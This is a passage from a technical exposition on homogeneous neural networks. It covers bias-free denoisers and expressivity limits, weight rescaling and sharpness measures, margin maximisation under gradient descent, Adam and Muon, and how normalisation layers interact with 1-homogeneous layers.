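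They also examined the Jacobian. Its rows act as averaging filters that widen as the noise increases but avoid blurring across edges. The sum of its squared singular values, roughly the number of dimensions that the network preserves, fell approximately in proportion to $1/s$. The noise that survives has energy equal to $s^2$ times this sum, so the squared error grew in proportion to $s$ rather than $s^2$. The benefit extended to uniformly distributed noise. When the images were also blurred, bias-free networks still worked at new noise levels but were no better than biased ones at new levels of blur.

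Markou (2026), in *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser*, uses leaky ReLU instead of GELU to make the denoiser exactly homogeneous, and trains it on noise up to about level 64. The peak signal-to-noise ratio measures the quality of the output, and an increase of 10 decibels (dB) means a squared error ten times smaller. Quality declined smoothly beyond the training range, from 28.9 dB at level 65 to 22.8 dB at 150 and 20.0 dB at 200, where the noisy input had only 7.4 dB.

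Markou also checked the equation $f(ay)=af(y)$ directly and found relative errors below 0.0001, which is rounding error. Adding a single LayerNorm, which removes the scale of its input, raises the error to about 0.9.

This is weaker evidence about biases than the earlier experiment, because Markou trained only one network, without a matching one that had biases. Markou also clipped every noisy image to the valid pixel range before passing it to the network. Clipping is not homogeneous, so the whole procedure does not satisfy the equation even though the network does, and the scaling argument above no longer applies exactly.

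Mohan and colleagues found the Jacobian $J$ approximately symmetric for ten test images, but Markou measured $\lVert J-J^\top\rVert/\lVert J\rVert=0.93$, on a scale where 0 is symmetric and 2 is the maximum. Both results are compatible with homogeneity, since every linear map is 1-homogeneous whether or not its matrix is symmetric. Symmetry matters because some methods that reuse a denoiser for other tasks, such as deblurring, have convergence guarantees that assume it.

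### What bias-free networks cannot express

With enough neurons, ReLU networks with biases can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, but networks without biases are limited to 1-homogeneous functions. Their output is always zero at the origin and cannot change sign along a ray from the origin. The sign of the output therefore cannot separate points inside a circle around the origin from points outside it, however deep the network is.

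If a bias-free ReLU network has a single input, 1-homogeneity means the graph of its output is two half-lines that meet at the origin, so adding depth does not let it represent more functions. *Lottery Tickets with Nonzero Biases* (2021) gives the explicit form $w_+\sigma(x)+w_-\sigma(-x)$ for every such network.

Two-layer networks have a further limitation in any number of dimensions. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2024), in *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Like Linear Networks?*, prove that the only odd functions they can express, meaning functions with $f(-x)=-f(x)$, are linear. The proof starts from the identity $\sigma(z)=\tfrac12(z+\lvert z\rvert)$. A two-layer network with first-layer weight vectors $v_h$ and output weights $w_h$ is then

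$$\sum_h w_h\,\sigma(v_h^\top x)=\tfrac12\sum_h w_h\,v_h^\top x+\tfrac12\sum_h w_h\,\lvert v_h^\top x\rvert .$$

The first sum is linear. The second is even, so it takes the same value at $x$ and $-x$. If the whole function is odd, its even part must be zero, so only the linear part remains. The running example splits into $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)$ and $\lvert x_1\rvert-\tfrac12\lvert x_1-x_2\rvert$. At $(3,1)$ these are 2 and 2, which add to 4. At $(-3,-1)$ they are $-2$ and 2, which cancel. Leaky ReLU splits in the same way with different coefficients, so the result holds for it too.

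The limitation carries over to classification. Suppose the labels are $+1$ and $-1$, and opposite points always have opposite labels. Write the network as $\ell(x)+e(x)$, with $\ell$ linear and $e$ even. If it classifies a point $x$ labelled $+1$ correctly, then $\ell(x)+e(x)>0$. If it also classifies $-x$ correctly, then $-\ell(x)+e(x)<0$. Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives $\ell(x)>0$, so the linear part alone classifies both points correctly. A two-layer bias-free network can therefore solve a problem with this symmetry only if a linear classifier can. For example, it cannot learn six equal sectors around the origin with alternating labels.

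Symmetric data also affects training. Zhang and colleagues show that when every example $(x,y)$ in a dataset has a partner $(-x,-y)$, a two-layer bias-free ReLU network that starts from very small weights learns the same linear function as a network without activation functions, but half as fast and with weights $\sqrt2$ times larger. The proof assumes an idealised starting point, but simulations from ordinary small random weights matched the result to within 0.3%. They warn that some results about bias-free ReLU networks may really be results about linear ones, and that adding mirrored examples to a dataset can make a learnable task unlearnable.

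Biases have been suggested as one way to obtain properly non-linear behaviour, but *Bias-driven Alignment of Linear and ReLU Networks* reports experiments in which adding biases made the learning dynamics of ReLU networks more like those of linear models.

A third layer removes the restriction on odd functions. Zhang and colleagues give the example

$$g(x)=\sigma\big(\sigma(x_1)-\sigma(x_2)\big)-\sigma\big(\sigma(-x_1)-\sigma(-x_2)\big).$$

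Replacing $x$ by $-x$ swaps the two terms, so $g$ is odd. It is not linear, because $g(1,0)=1$ and $g(0,1)=0$, while $g(1,1)=0$ instead of 1.

Bias-free ReLU networks with enough layers can express every 1-homogeneous continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces. By a standard theorem, every such function $f$ is the output of some ReLU network with biases. Since $f$ is 1-homogeneous, $f(x)=f(ax)/a$ for every $a>0$. As $a$ grows, the right-hand side tends to the output at $x$ of the same network without its biases. The left-hand side does not depend on $a$, so it equals this limit, and deleting the biases does not change the function.

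Appending a constant coordinate of 1 to every input lets the network represent functions that are not 1-homogeneous. The weights on that coordinate act as biases, and later layers can pass the 1 on unchanged because $\sigma(1)=1$. The network is still 1-homogeneous in the extended input, but scaling only the original input no longer necessarily scales the output by the same factor.

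## Rescaling the weights of a homogeneous network

Take a bias-free ReLU network with $D$ layers and multiply every weight by $a>0$. The first layer's output grows by a factor of $a$. The second layer receives an input $a$ times larger and multiplies it by weights $a$ times larger, so its output grows by $a^2$. After $D$ layers,

$$f(x;a\theta)=a^D f(x;\theta),$$

where $\theta$ is the vector of all the weights. The network is therefore $D$-homogeneous in its weights, although it is only 1-homogeneous in its input. In the running example $\sigma(2x_1)-\sigma(x_1-x_2)$, doubling every weight gives $2\sigma(4x_1)-2\sigma(2x_1-2x_2)$. At $(3,1)$ this is $24-8=16$, four times the original output of 4.

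When the weights are scaled by $a$, a bias in layer $j$ must be scaled by $a^j$ to match the signal it is added to, so a single factor does not work for all the parameters. Networks that are homogeneous when different parameters are scaled by different powers of $a$ are called quasi-homogeneous.

Homogeneity also permits a rescaling with no effect at all. Multiply the incoming weights $w$ of one hidden neuron by $c>0$ and divide its outgoing weight $v$ by $c$:

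$$\tfrac{v}{c}\,\sigma(c\,w^\top x)=v\,\sigma(w^\top x).$$

For example, $\sigma(2x_1)$ and $\tfrac1{10}\sigma(20x_1)$ are the same function. If the neuron has a bias, the rescaling must also multiply it by $c$. In *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks*, Terin (2026) applied 200 such random rescalings to trained networks. The outputs changed by about $10^{-17}$ at most, which is rounding error. Rescaling can still change the product of the layers' spectral norms, and therefore the product bound.

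The weights of each hidden neuron can be rescaled by a freely chosen $c$, so the function depends on fewer numbers than there are weights. In *G-SGD*, Meng, Zheng and colleagues (2019) count these numbers using paths from an input to an output. The value of a path is the product of the weights along it, and rescaling leaves it unchanged because $c$ and $1/c$ cancel. They prove that a network with $m$ weights and $H$ hidden neurons has $m-H$ independent path values. The running example has six weights (one of them zero) and two hidden neurons, so it has four independent path values. Path values alone do not fully determine the function. The networks $\sigma(2x_1)$ and $-\sigma(-2x_1)$ both have the path value 2 but are different functions, so Meng and colleagues also fix the signs of some of the weights.

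### Identical functions with different sharpness

A minimum of the training loss is sharp if small changes to the weights raise the loss a lot, and flat if they do not. According to an old hypothesis, flat minima generalise better, meaning that performance on new data stays closer to performance on the training data. A common measure of sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights.

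Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that rescaling undermines this measure. The smallest example is the network $w_2\,\sigma(w_1x)$ with one training example, $x=1$ and $y=1$, and loss $\tfrac12(f-1)^2$. All positive weights with $w_1w_2=1$ fit the example perfectly and give the same function. The Hessian at such a point is

$$\begin{pmatrix}w_2^2&1\\1&w_1^2\end{pmatrix},$$

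with eigenvalues $0$ and $w_1^2+w_2^2$. The largest eigenvalue is 2 at $(1,1)$, about 9.1 at $(3,\tfrac13)$ and about 10,000 at $(100,0.01)$.

In general, multiplying the first layer by $c$ and dividing the second by $c$ divides the first layer's block of the Hessian by $c^2$ and multiplies the second layer's block by $c^2$. Rescaling can therefore turn any minimum with a nonzero Hessian into an equivalent minimum whose Hessian has an arbitrarily large top eigenvalue. In deeper networks, rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once.

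Two other definitions of flatness also fail. One uses the volume of the connected region around a minimum in which the loss stays nearly constant. Dinh and colleagues prove that this volume is infinite for every minimum with nonzero layers, so all such minima count as equally flat. The other uses the highest loss within a fixed distance of the minimum. Rescaling can shrink the first layer until the point where that layer is zero falls within this distance. The network ignores its input at that point, so the loss there is usually high and the minimum counts as sharp.

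Raw sharpness therefore can't explain generalisation by itself, since networks with identical predictions can have almost any sharpness. Sharpness may still correlate with generalisation among the minima that training finds, and Dinh and colleagues acknowledge earlier experiments that found such a correlation. They conclude that a definition of flatness must account for how the weights represent the function.

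### Measures that rescaling does not change

The most direct reply is to let each weight move in proportion to its own size. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, define adaptive sharpness as

$$\max_{\lVert T_w^{-1}\varepsilon\rVert\le\rho}\;L(w+\varepsilon)-L(w),\qquad T_w=\mathrm{diag}(|w_1|,\dots,|w_m|).$$

Multiplying a weight by $c$ multiplies its permitted change by $c$, so the perturbed networks compute the same set of functions as before and the maximum is unchanged. The corresponding Hessian has entries $|w_i|H_{ij}|w_j|$. In the two-weight example, all four entries equal 1 whenever $w_1w_2=1$, so the largest eigenvalue is 2 at every minimum.

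Kwon and colleagues compared both sharpness measures with the generalisation gap, the loss on new data minus the training loss, in networks trained with different settings. The rank correlation was 0.174 for ordinary sharpness and 0.636 for adaptive sharpness. Most of the improvement seems to come from weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights. When only weight decay varied, switching from ordinary to adaptive sharpness raised the correlation from $-0.297$ to $0.534$. The increase was much smaller when only batch size varied (0.667 to 0.696) or only learning rate varied (0.563 to 0.577). We would expect this if ordinary sharpness partly measured the size of the weights.

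Results in larger settings have been less encouraging. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested adaptive sharpness on image classifiers and on fine-tuned image and language models, mostly transformers. Adaptive sharpness did not correlate well with generalisation, but it did correlate with training settings such as the learning rate. In several cases, sharper networks had lower error on data unlike the training data.

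*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) uses another invariant measure, the entropy of the Hessian's normalised eigenvalues, and treats invariance as necessary but not sufficient for a correlation with generalisation. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) measures curvature relative to the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the weights affect the predicted probabilities. This measure is invariant under every smooth change of variables if the matrix is exact, but the experiments use an estimate, so in them the invariance is only approximate.

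In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested sharpness together with a measure of the network's complexity. They predicted that a network lower than another on both would have the smaller generalisation gap, and counted how often this prediction failed. They tried sixteen pairs of measures, all with adaptive sharpness. Suitable pairs explained much of the variation in most settings, but some settings remained only partly explained. Sharpness over fairly large perturbations usually worked much better than curvature at the minimum, which could fail despite being invariant to rescaling. Complexity was most reliable when computed from the network's outputs. The norm of the weights changes under rescaling, but it still worked well for networks trained with weight decay.

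### A quantity that gradient flow conserves

The same rescaling also restricts how training can move the weights. Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, so that $\dot\theta=-\nabla L(\theta)$, where the dot denotes a derivative with respect to time. Let $u$ be the incoming weights of a hidden neuron and $v$ its outgoing weights. The loss $L(cu,v/c)$ does not depend on $c$. Differentiating it at $c=1$ gives

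$$u^\top\nabla_uL-v^\top\nabla_vL=0 .$$

Under gradient flow, $\lVert u\rVert^2$ changes at the rate $-2u^\top\nabla_uL$ and $\lVert v\rVert^2$ at the rate $-2v^\top\nabla_vL$. These rates are equal, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert v\rVert^2\big)=0 .$$

Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved this law by working through the gradients layer by layer. Summing it over a layer's neurons shows that the difference between the squared norms of two consecutive layers also stays fixed, where a layer's squared norm is the sum of its squared weights. This layer-wide version also holds for convolutional networks.

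In the two-weight example, the conserved quantity is $w_1^2-w_2^2$. Gradient flow from $(2,0)$ ends at about $(2.06,0.49)$, where the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 4.5. Gradient flow from $(0.1,0)$ ends very close to $(1,1)$, where the eigenvalue is 2, the lowest possible. Small initial weights therefore lead to a nearly balanced minimum, and gradient flow cannot reach the sharp minimum at $(100,0.01)$ unless it starts with the same large value of $w_1^2-w_2^2$. This helps explain how raw sharpness can be informative about trained networks even though rescaling can make it arbitrarily large.

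With a finite step size $\eta$, the law is only approximate. The terms proportional to $\eta$ cancel, but each step changes the difference by $\eta^2(\lVert\nabla_uL\rVert^2-\lVert\nabla_vL\rVert^2)$. Du and colleagues trained a three-layer ReLU network for 10,000 steps from two starting points. The table gives the squared norms of the three layers. The initial norms are calculated from the variances of the random weights.

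| Start | Initial squared norms | Final squared norms |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | about 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 42.90, 43.76, 43.68 |
| Unbalanced | about 10, 1, 0.1 | 55.50, 45.65, 45.46 |

In the unbalanced run, the difference between the first two layers rose only slightly, from about 9 to 9.85. Their ratio fell from about 10 to 1.2 because both layers grew.

Weight decay, which adds $\tfrac\lambda2\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss, removes the imbalance by shrinking the difference in proportion to $e^{-2\lambda t}$. Terin instead penalises only the imbalance, using the squared logarithm of the ratio $\lVert u\rVert/\lVert v\rVert$. In a small regression problem, training with this penalty stayed stable at a learning rate of 0.02, where ordinary training did not. However, the validation error at that rate was higher with the penalty (0.568) than without it (0.521).

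### The normalised margin

For a classifier with labels $y=\pm1$ and one output, the margin of an example is $q=y\,f(x;\theta)$. A common loss is the exponential loss $L=\sum_n e^{-q_n}$, where $n$ runs over the $N$ training examples. By homogeneity in the weights, multiplying $\theta$ by $a>1$ multiplies every margin by $a^D$. If all the margins are positive, this lowers the loss without changing any prediction. In the running example, doubling the weights raises the score at $(3,1)$ from 4 to 16. If the label is $+1$, the example's loss falls from 0.018 to about $10^{-7}$.

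The raw margin can therefore grow without any improvement in the classifier. The normalised margin removes this effect:

$$\gamma(\theta)=\min_n\frac{y_n f(x_n;\theta)}{\lVert\theta\rVert^D}.$$

The normalized margin is the smallest margin the network would have on any training example if all its weights were rescaled by the same factor to give $\lVert\theta\rVert=1$. Increasing it requires changing the direction of $\theta$.

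Rescaling individual neurons affects $\gamma$ because it changes $\lVert\theta\rVert$. For the network $w_2\,\sigma(w_1x)$ at $x=1$, the normalised margin is 0.5 with weights $(1,1)$ and 0.11 with weights $(3,\tfrac13)$. Dividing the margin by the product of the layers' norms instead of $\lVert\theta\rVert^D$ gives a version that does not change when whole layers are rescaled against each other.

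Lyu and Li proved in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* that training tends to increase $\gamma$ even though $\gamma$ does not appear in the loss. Their main theorem covers gradient flow on networks that are locally Lipschitz, are $D$-homogeneous in their weights and satisfy a chain rule, including bias-free ReLU networks. The loss can be exponential, logistic or cross-entropy. The theorem also assumes that at some time $t_0$ the loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly, which for the exponential loss means $L<1$.

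After $t_0$, the smoothed margin

$$\tilde\gamma(\theta)=\frac{\log(1/L(\theta))}{\lVert\theta\rVert^D}$$

never decreases. The loss tends to zero and $\lVert\theta\rVert$ tends to infinity, and $\tilde\gamma$ and $\gamma$ converge to the same value. Any limit of the direction $\theta/\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the direction of a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of the problem

$$\text{minimise }\tfrac12\lVert\theta\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_nf(x_n;\theta)\ge1\text{ for every }n .$$

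Solving this problem is equivalent to maximising $\gamma$. A KKT point meets the first-order conditions for a solution, which require $\theta$ to be a combination, with non-negative coefficients, of the gradients of the margins that equal 1. Ji and Telgarsky later proved that the direction converges under gradient flow for networks built from standard components.

### Why the smoothed margin cannot decrease

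The proof combines Euler's identity with a split of the motion into a change of length and a change of direction. Write $\rho=\lVert\theta\rVert$. Euler's identity in the weights is $\theta^\top\nabla q_n=Dq_n$, so under gradient flow

$$\rho\dot\rho=\theta^\top\dot\theta=D\sum_n e^{-q_n}q_n\ge D\,L\log(1/L).$$

The inequality holds because each term $e^{-q_n}$ is at most $L$, so every $q_n$ is at least $\log(1/L)$. Since $L<1$, this also shows that the weights are growing.

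The loss falls at the rate $-\dot L=\lVert\dot\theta\rVert^2$. The speed $\lVert\dot\theta\rVert$ is at least as large as its radial part $\dot\rho$, so $-\dot L\ge\dot\rho^2$. Now differentiate the logarithm of the smoothed margin and use the two inequalities in turn:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\tilde\gamma=\frac{-\dot L}{L\log(1/L)}-D\frac{\dot\rho}{\rho}\;\ge\;\frac{D\,\dot\rho^2}{\rho\dot\rho}-D\frac{\dot\rho}{\rho}=0 .$$

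The derivation omits the part of the motion that changes the direction of $\theta$. Including it shows that $\tilde\gamma$ strictly increases whenever the direction is changing.

The smoothed margin also has an upper bound, so the direction cannot keep changing quickly relative to the growth of $\log\rho$. At times when the direction has almost stopped changing, $\theta$ is nearly parallel to $-\nabla L=\sum_ne^{-q_n}\nabla q_n$. The weights $e^{-q_n}$ are concentrated on the examples with the smallest margins, so this is nearly the KKT condition. Lyu and Li complete the proof by showing that limits of such approximate KKT points are exact KKT points.

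### Finite training and local optima

The convergence is extremely slow. The loss falls roughly as $1/t$, and the norm of the weights grows as $(\log t)^{1/D}$. If a 10-layer network follows this formula, the norm of its weights grows by only about 7% as $t$ goes from a thousand to a million.

Lyu and Li's bounds imply that $\gamma$ exceeds $\tilde\gamma$ by a fraction of at most $\log N/\log(1/L)$. With $N=60{,}000$ examples, $\log N$ is 11, so guaranteeing that the two margins differ by at most 10% requires a loss of about $10^{-48}$, far lower than ordinary training reaches. In experiments on the MNIST handwritten digits, Lyu and Li sped up training by raising the learning rate as the loss fell, which brought the loss below $10^{-800}$. The normalised margin reached about 0.0012 after 10,000 epochs (passes through the data), compared with 0.00018 at a constant learning rate.

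The limit need not have the largest possible margin. For linear classifiers every KKT point is optimal, but this fails for a ReLU network with two hidden neurons. Let the training inputs be $(0.8,0.6)$ and $(-0.8,0.6)$, both with label $+1$. Suppose each neuron's incoming weight vector has length $s$ and points at a different input, and both outgoing weights equal $s$. Each neuron is then inactive on the other neuron's input. Both margins are $s^2$ and $\lVert\theta\rVert^2=4s^2$, so the normalised margin is $\gamma=0.25$. Gradient flow from this start only increases $s$, so $\gamma$ stays at 0.25.

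A single neuron pointing along $(0,1)$ achieves a larger $\gamma$. With incoming and outgoing weights of length $s$, it gives margins of $0.6s^2$ and $\lVert\theta\rVert^2=2s^2$, so $\gamma=0.3$. The first solution satisfies the KKT conditions and every assumption of the theorem, but it does not maximize $\gamma$.

The theorem for gradient descent with finite steps is also narrower. It assumes that the network is twice continuously differentiable in its weights away from zero, which excludes ReLU networks. It makes this assumption because there is no known lower bound on how much a step reduces the loss at a kink.

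### Networks that are only nearly homogeneous

Biases, residual connections and activations such as GELU all break exact homogeneity. Earlier extensions by Nacson, Kunin and others allowed different groups of parameters to have different degrees, but they did not cover many common activations. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, require only that the error in Euler's identity grows more slowly than the output can. A network is near-$k$-homogeneous if

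$$\lvert\theta^\top\nabla f(x;\theta)-k\,f(x;\theta)\rvert\le p'(\lVert\theta\rVert)$$

for some polynomial $p$ of degree at most $k$ with non-negative coefficients, and if $f$ and its gradient satisfy similar growth limits. The error then grows no faster than $\lVert\theta\rVert^{k-1}$.

For example, the residual network $v\,(x+w_2\,\sigma(w_1x))$ is the sum of $vx$, which has degree 1 in the weights, and $v\,w_2\,\sigma(w_1x)$, which has degree 3. It is near-3-homogeneous. If we multiply the weights by $a$ and divide the output by $a^3$, the result tends to $v\,w_2\,\sigma(w_1x)$ as $a$ grows. Cai and colleagues call this limit the homogenisation of the network.

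They prove that under gradient flow a modified normalised margin increases and the direction of the weights converges. If the network is also continuously differentiable and its gradient has a suitable limit, the weights converge to the direction of a KKT point of the margin problem for the homogenisation. This last result excludes ReLU networks. The version for gradient descent holds for any fixed step size if the loss is already small enough for that step size, but it requires a twice differentiable network.

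The starting condition is stricter than before, because the loss must be low enough that the smallest margin exceeds the largest possible contribution of the non-homogeneous part. Some weights meet this condition whenever the homogenisation can classify the training data correctly, but this doesn't show that training will reach them. Cai and colleagues prove that training reaches such weights for one two-layer residual network on symmetric data.

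The theory covers ResNets without batch normalisation, the VGG image classifiers and networks with GELU or SwiGLU activations. It does not cover normalisation layers or softmax attention, so it excludes standard transformers. The homogenisation may also be a poor description of a residual network with weights of ordinary size, because it loses the skip connection in the small example above.

### Adam and Muon maximise different margins

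The theorems so far concern plain gradient descent, but most large models are trained with other optimisers. For each weight, Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Muon takes a running average of the gradient for a whole weight matrix and sets all its nonzero singular values to 1.

Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, prove that Adam and Muon also lead to KKT points of a margin problem, but with a different norm in place of $\lVert\theta\rVert$. The norm is $\ell_\infty$, the largest absolute value of any weight, for Adam, and the largest spectral norm of any weight matrix for Muon.

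The choice of norm affects which classifier has the largest margin. Consider a linear classifier with one training example, $(2,1)$, labelled $+1$. The Euclidean margin is largest when the weights point along $(2,1)$, but the $\ell_\infty$ margin is largest when they point along $(1,1)$, because raising the smaller weight to match the larger one does not increase the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

The proof shows that both optimisers eventually behave like simpler ones. As the learning rate decays, the gradient changes little over the period that the running averages cover, so the averages approach the current gradient in every relevant coordinate. Adam's update then approaches the sign of the gradient, which is the steepest direction under the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

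Several assumptions separate this result from ordinary training. The analysis is in continuous time, and the learning rate must decay faster than $t^{1/k-1}$ for a network of degree $k$, but slowly enough that its integral is infinite. Gronich and Vardi assume, rather than prove, that the direction of the weights converges to a direction with a positive margin. They also leave out the small constant that Adam normally adds to its denominator. As the gradients shrink towards zero, that constant would eventually dominate the denominator and make Adam behave like gradient descent, although in practice it is usually negligible throughout training.

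The networks must also be smooth in their weights, which rules out ReLU but allows squared ReLU. The proof extends to ReLU networks if the sign of each neuron's input on each training example eventually stops changing. Gronich and Vardi tested both activations in two-layer networks that classified 2,048 MNIST digits as odd or even. Normalised gradient descent reached the largest Euclidean margin, Muon the largest spectral margin, and Adam and a sign-based optimiser the largest $\ell_\infty$ margins. The ReLU networks followed the same pattern, even though they appeared not to meet the sign condition.

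## When normalisation layers leave the outputs unchanged

The margin theorems exclude normalisation layers, which divide activations by a measure of their size, even though most large networks contain them. The claim that such a layer "changes nothing" can mean four things, each true under different conditions: rescaling the layer's input doesn't affect its output, adding the layer to a network doesn't affect the predictions, software can merge the layer into its neighbours, or networks with and without the layer can represent the same functions.

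### RMSNorm, LayerNorm and BatchNorm

Let $h$ be a vector of $d$ activations. RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019) introduced in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, divides $h$ by its root mean square:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)=g\odot\frac{h}{r(h)},\qquad r(h)=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_i h_i^2+\varepsilon}.$$

Here $g$ is the gain, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, often about $10^{-5}$, that prevents division by zero. LayerNorm first subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the coordinates, and it adds a learned shift $\beta$ at the end:

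$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h)=g\odot\frac{h-\mu}{\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_i(h_i-\mu)^2+\varepsilon}}+\beta .$$

Apart from the shift, LayerNorm is therefore RMSNorm applied to the centred vector $h-\mu$. In a transformer, both act on each token's vector separately. For $h=(6,2)$, with gains of 1, no shift and $\varepsilon=0$, the root mean square is $\sqrt{20}\approx4.47$ and RMSNorm gives $(1.342,\,0.447)$. LayerNorm subtracts the mean, 4, to get $(2,-2)$, then divides by the root mean square of that vector, 2, to get $(1,-1)$.

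BatchNorm treats each coordinate separately and compares examples with one another:

$$\mathrm{BatchNorm}(h)_i=g_i\,\frac{h_i-m_i}{\sqrt{v_i+\varepsilon}}+\beta_i .$$

During training, BatchNorm's $m_i$ and $v_i$ are the mean and variance of coordinate $i$ over the current batch. At inference they are fixed numbers, usually running averages from training, so BatchNorm is an affine map. LayerNorm and RMSNorm compute their statistics from each input vector, so they stay non-linear at inference.

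*Survey and Evaluation of Converging Architecture in LLMs* (2024) describes BatchNorm as effective for convolutional networks but unsuitable for language models, because text length varies. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), modern language models such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen use RMSNorm.

### Rescaling the input or the weights before the layer

With $\varepsilon=0$, multiplying $h$ by $a>0$ also multiplies $r(h)$ by $a$, and the two factors cancel. RMSNorm is therefore scale-invariant, and so is LayerNorm, because the mean and standard deviation also scale with $h$. If $h=Wx$ with no bias, multiplying $W$ by $a$ also leaves the output unchanged.

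Zhang and Sennrich compare how the layers respond to several such changes. The table shows whether each layer's output stays the same, assuming $\varepsilon=0$ and no bias between the weights and the layer. The column for BatchNorm at inference follows from the fact that BatchNorm is then a fixed affine map.

| Change | BatchNorm in training | BatchNorm at inference | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
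| Multiply the whole weight matrix by $a$ | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Multiply one neuron's weights by $a$ | yes | no | no | no |
| Add the same vector to every neuron's weights | no | no | yes | no |
| Multiply every input by $a$ | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Multiply a single input by $a$ | no | no | yes | yes |
| Add the same vector to every input | yes | no | no | no |

Which factors a normalisation layer cancels depends on what it averages over. BatchNorm computes a separate mean and variance for each neuron across the batch, so it cancels a factor that multiplies one neuron in every example. RMSNorm and LayerNorm divide all the neurons of an example by the same number, so they cancel a factor that multiplies the whole example.

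Suppose a neuron has the values 1, 2 and 3 on a batch of three examples. BatchNorm turns these into $-1.22$, $0$ and $1.22$, and doubling all three values leaves these outputs unchanged. Doubling only the last value changes all three outputs, to $-0.93$, $-0.46$ and $1.39$. At inference, with the mean and variance fixed at 2 and $\tfrac23$, doubling the value 3 changes its output from 1.22 to 4.90.

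Normalising by any positive, 1-homogeneous measure of size, not only the root mean square, gives a scale-invariant layer. Zhang and Sennrich also tried the root mean square of only the first 6.25% of the coordinates. In *MXNorm*, McLean, Prince and colleagues (2026) estimate the root mean square from the largest absolute value in each block of coordinates, which some low-precision number formats require anyway. They trained Llama 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters this way and found little loss of training accuracy.

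Zhang and Sennrich proposed that LayerNorm works because it is invariant to rescaling, and that centring is unnecessary. They tested this on English–German translation, measured in BLEU (higher is better). On the 2014 test set, a recurrent network scored 21.7 without normalisation, 22.6 with LayerNorm and 22.4 with RMSNorm, which omits centring. This is good evidence that the network doesn't need centring. However, dividing by the Euclidean norm instead of the root mean square gave only 20.7. The two divisors differ by a constant factor of $\sqrt d$ and give the same invariance, so invariance to rescaling can't be the whole explanation. The size of the layer's output must matter too, at least for training.

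### Inserting RMSNorm into a chain of 1-homogeneous layers

Scale invariance is a property of the normalisation layer itself, so adding a scale-invariant layer to a network can still change the network's outputs.

Split a network at the point of insertion, so that $f(x)=T(B(x))$, where $B$ contains the layers before that point and $T$ the layers after it. Suppose $T$ is 1-homogeneous, as a bias-free ReLU network is. Write $h=B(x)$ and insert an RMSNorm layer with all gains equal to 1. The new network computes

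$$\tilde f(x)=T\!\left(\frac{h}{r(h)}\right)=\frac{T(h)}{r(h)}=\frac{f(x)}{r(h)} .$$

The inserted layer therefore divides every output by the same positive number, which depends on the input. As with a change in an image's contrast, this leaves the predicted class unchanged. The proof puts no conditions on $B$, which can contain biases or attention. It also holds for any $\varepsilon$, because it only requires $r(h)$ to be positive. If $T$ has degree $k$ instead of 1, the divisor is $r(h)^k$.

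For the input $(3,1)$, the running example $\sigma(2x_1)-\sigma(x_1-x_2)$ has the hidden vector $(6,2)$. To turn it into a two-class classifier, let the output matrix have rows $(1,-1)$ and $(0,1)$. The table compares the results with and without RMSNorm on the hidden vector, taking $\varepsilon=0$.

| | Without RMSNorm | With RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden vector passed to the output matrix | $(6,\,2)$ | $(1.342,\,0.447)$ |
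| Scores | $(4,\,2)$ | $(0.894,\,0.447)$ |
| Softmax probability of the first class | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Scores after a final RMSNorm | $(1.265,\,0.632)$ | $(1.265,\,0.632)$ |

The network predicts the first class in both columns, but less confidently with RMSNorm. For the fainter input $(1.5,0.5)$, the original network gives the first class a probability of 0.73, while the network with RMSNorm still gives 0.61. Inserting the layer can therefore change which of two inputs the network is more confident about. In a regression network, it changes the prediction itself.

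A final RMSNorm removes the difference exactly when $\varepsilon=0$, because the two score vectors are positive multiples of each other. Any later computation, including a softmax, then has identical inputs. For the same reason, if several RMSNorm layers are in one chain of 1-homogeneous layers, only the last affects the output.

Unequal gains can change the prediction. With gains of 1 and 3, for example, the normalised hidden vector becomes $(1.342,\,1.342)$ and the scores become $(0,\,1.342)$, which changes the prediction. The result still holds if we compare the normalised network with one that has the same gains but no division.

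### Biases, centring, residual sums and attention

In the proof, a single factor $1/r(h)$ passes through every layer in $T$. Several common components prevent this.

A bias after the inserted layer does not shrink with the signal. Adding the bias $(0,1)$ to the scores above gives $(4,3)$ without RMSNorm and $(0.894,\,1.447)$ with it, so inserting RMSNorm changes the predicted class from the first to the second.

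The result also no longer holds if LayerNorm replaces RMSNorm, because centring changes the vector's direction as well as its length. At the input $(1.5,-0.5)$, the hidden vector is $(3,2)$ and the scores are $(1,2)$, so the network predicts the second class. LayerNorm turns $(3,2)$ into $(1,-1)$, which changes the scores to $(2,-1)$ and the prediction to the first class.

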